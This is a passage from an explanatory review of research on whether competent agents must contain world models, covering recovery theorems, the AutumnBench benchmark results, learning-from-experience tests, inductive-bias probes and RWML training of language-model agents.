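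A policy for one long-term reward contains some information about the dynamics, but not much. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that someone who initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities gains S log₂ A bits by learning the optimal policy for an environment with S states and A actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits of information on 1,900 free probabilities. This calculation covers only the policy, and a single-reward agent's value head can contain much more, as Letcher and colleagues showed by recovering dynamics from exact values.

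Richens and colleagues tested their recovery procedure in a small, randomly generated environment. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, and agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed some goals completely, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents handled deeper goals. The procedure can therefore work for agents that are good on average but unreliable on particular goals, at least in a small environment.

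### Random policies and hidden states

The original theorem applies only to deterministic policies. An agent that chooses between the two lamp options by coin toss succeeds half the time, however well the switch works. That is always at least half the best possible rate, so the agent can have a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything about the switch. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the result still holds for random policies if δ is below 0.5, though with a looser bound.

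Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random policies and replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average, δ̄, over the test goals. With n trials per goal and one convenient choice of constants, the average error is at most

1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This supports what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment, where a few complete failures did not ruin the recovered model.

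Nayebi and Cifuentes reach different conclusions about environments that the agent can't fully observe. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities are still recoverable even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first move, the arm can act at random until it has pressed the switch ten times, and it can succeed without detecting that the lamp was lit. It only has to know which option is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and that adding a time penalty might also break it.

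Nayebi's goals do refer to observations, and the conclusion is more limited. The agent's memory has to distinguish two histories if they lead to clearly different predictions on the test goals. If no test depends on the lamp, the agent doesn't have to track it, just as reward A in the two-bit example didn't require a model to keep y. Nayebi's version is closer to the situation of a robot with a camera, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot's memory contains what an untested reward would require.

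### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. For any δ below 1, a suboptimal policy of this kind fails the performance condition on some sufficiently deep goal. This result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which needs competence only up to a fixed depth and allows policies with memory, but it makes a single guarantee for the whole environment less useful.

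Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n trials, and record the lowest r at which it prefers the smaller number. For the lamp switch and ten presses, a perfect agent first does this at r = 7, and the estimate is 7.5/11, or 0.68. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, the error is at most

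1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For the switch, this is 0.045 with δ = 0 and 0.083 with δ = 0.1. The first term shrinks as the number of trials grows, but the second doesn't.

This approach suits changing rewards because an agent might know how the drawer works but not how the lamp works, which would make a new drawer task a safer choice than a new lamp task. However, the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether it falls in the range implied by the agent's choices. An experimenter can therefore use it only to audit an agent in an environment whose transition probabilities are already known.

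### Recoverable and usable models

These theorems show what information a policy contains, but not whether the agent can use it for a new reward. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

A policy could be stored as an enormous table with a row for every goal and history. If the actions in the table are good enough, they determine the dynamics. But the table has no row for a reward that depends on how gently the arm closes the drawer. To optimize that reward, someone would have to recover the transition probabilities by querying the table, then run a planner on them. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 trials per goal, recovering them takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of states, so the method would be infeasible for the desk with 20 switches.

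The theorem's test goals are simple and form a small subset of all possible goals, yet learning to achieve them provides enough information, in principle, to plan for any reward. Value equivalence with enough policies and value functions leads to the same conclusion.

However, the theorems assume that an agent is already broadly competent, so they can't explain how it becomes competent or predict that an agent with a few skills will transfer to a new task. The TD-MPC2 model that earned high rewards on 30 fixed tasks despite inaccurate rollouts doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires competence on far more tasks.

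There is some evidence that a recovered model can be useful. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents able to carry out a range of language instructions must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those instructions. In tabletop robot tasks, a planner that searched with these partial models considered fewer actions and earned higher rewards than one that searched with full world models. Because the planner applied the model to the task, the result is better evidence that extracted models are useful than that agents reuse their models unaided.

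### WorldTest and AutumnBench

A more direct approach is to let an agent explore without a reward and then ask it several kinds of questions. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this protocol WorldTest. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of processes such as plant growth. The agent can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait or reset the world, and it decides when to stop exploring. It is told what type of question to expect but not the details.

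Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the correct final image from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes while the agent is interacting with the world, and the agent has to report when. Late answers earn partial credit.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.

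Of the three tasks, planning is the most like being given a new reward, because the agent sees the target only after it finishes exploring. The other two test knowledge of the dynamics that a planning score might not reflect.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models, and added Claude Opus 4.6 in a later revision. People scored 90.2%. The table shows the models' scores.

| Model | Overall | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
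|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Random guessing would score about 17% on the masked-frame task, so most of the models did only slightly better than chance. The comparison with people is uneven because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose that percentile to represent an engaged participant, so a typical person would score lower than 90.2%.

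Part of the gap between people and models comes from exploration. People triggered 92.5% of each world's rules on average, compared with 69% to 83% for the five original models. Four of those models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. People also used resets differently, often repeating almost the same actions afterwards, as if to test one change at a time. But poor coverage can't explain the whole gap. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules and scored only 25.6%, and some models kept relying on their original rules even after noticing evidence against them.

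Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world, and it did significantly worse than people on all three types of task. A low score can therefore reflect poor inference or planning as well as a poor world model.

The newest of these results is for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 55.8% on planning, compared with an average of about 25% for the five older models. Several stronger models have come out since, so the best score today may be considerably higher. The results show a large gap for the models tested, but they don't show that language-model agents have a fixed limit.

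### Learning from repeated experience

Other tests measure whether agents improve with experience. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, gave them the rulebook and a card database, and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Epoch AI has tested newer models, but since September 2026 it has analysed their learning curves internally instead of publishing them, so it is unclear from the published evidence whether the newest models learn from repeated play.

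ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) found clear improvement over 12 hours of interaction on 134 real-world tasks. Average scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the eventual limit, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β controls how gradual the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted curve goes from about 30 points after one hour to 51 after twelve. Since the same model showed no improvement in the card game, its ability to learn from experience seems to depend heavily on the setting. Neither test changes the reward after the agent has learned the environment, so an agent could improve by refining its approach to one task without building a reusable model.

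### Giving an old predictor a new target

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests reuse by changing what a trained network has to predict. Its method, the inductive-bias probe, starts with a proposed description of the environment's state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. The researchers create many small datasets whose answers depend only on that state, fine-tune the network on each one, and examine its predictions for new inputs.

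If the network has learned the proposed state, it should give the same prediction for inputs with the same state, and usually give different predictions across the datasets for inputs with different states. The second check is needed because a network that always gives the same answer would pass the first.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, it did badly. The formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the problem persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data, so a shortage of data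 is unlikely to be the cause.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the full arrangement of the pieces. That grouping is enough to predict legal moves, but a new task such as counting the black pieces requires the full board. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the true state.

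The networks only predicted sequences and had no goals or rewards, so these experiments don't test transfer in an agent. A poor result also doesn't prove the information is missing, because the datasets were small and more fine-tuning might recover it. The results do show that a network can predict accurately on its original task and still have a representation that is hard to adapt.

### Training language-model agents on dynamics

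*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests whether learning an environment's dynamics helps a language model act in it. Its method, RWML, trains the model to predict what the environment will return after each action. For example, if the agent goes to a side table, the model might predict that it will see a mug and a tomato there. In this stage, the model receives a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the agent succeeds at the task.

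The researchers tested RWML on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and τ² Bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests using software tools. They compared it with ordinary training on the exact wording of the next observation, using the same data. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, all tests | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tests | τ² Bench |
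|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Exact wording | 2.8% | 2.1% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 79.2% | 38.0% |
| Exact wording, then task reward | 80.4% | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 90.1% | 43.7% |

On ALFWorld, RWML more than doubled the success rate without any task reward, though training on task reward was far more effective. Combining the two worked best, with the largest gain on the unfamiliar tests. Training on exact wording with the same data gave no overall benefit on ALFWorld, so extra data alone doesn't explain these gains. On τ² Bench, the differences were smaller, and less certain because results varied between runs.

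The agents collected their data while attempting the training tasks, so their exploration was not task-free. The test tasks were also broadly similar to the training tasks. One network served as both world model and policy. Training it to predict consequences improved its choices, but the success rates don't show whether it used those predictions when acting or simply became a better policy.
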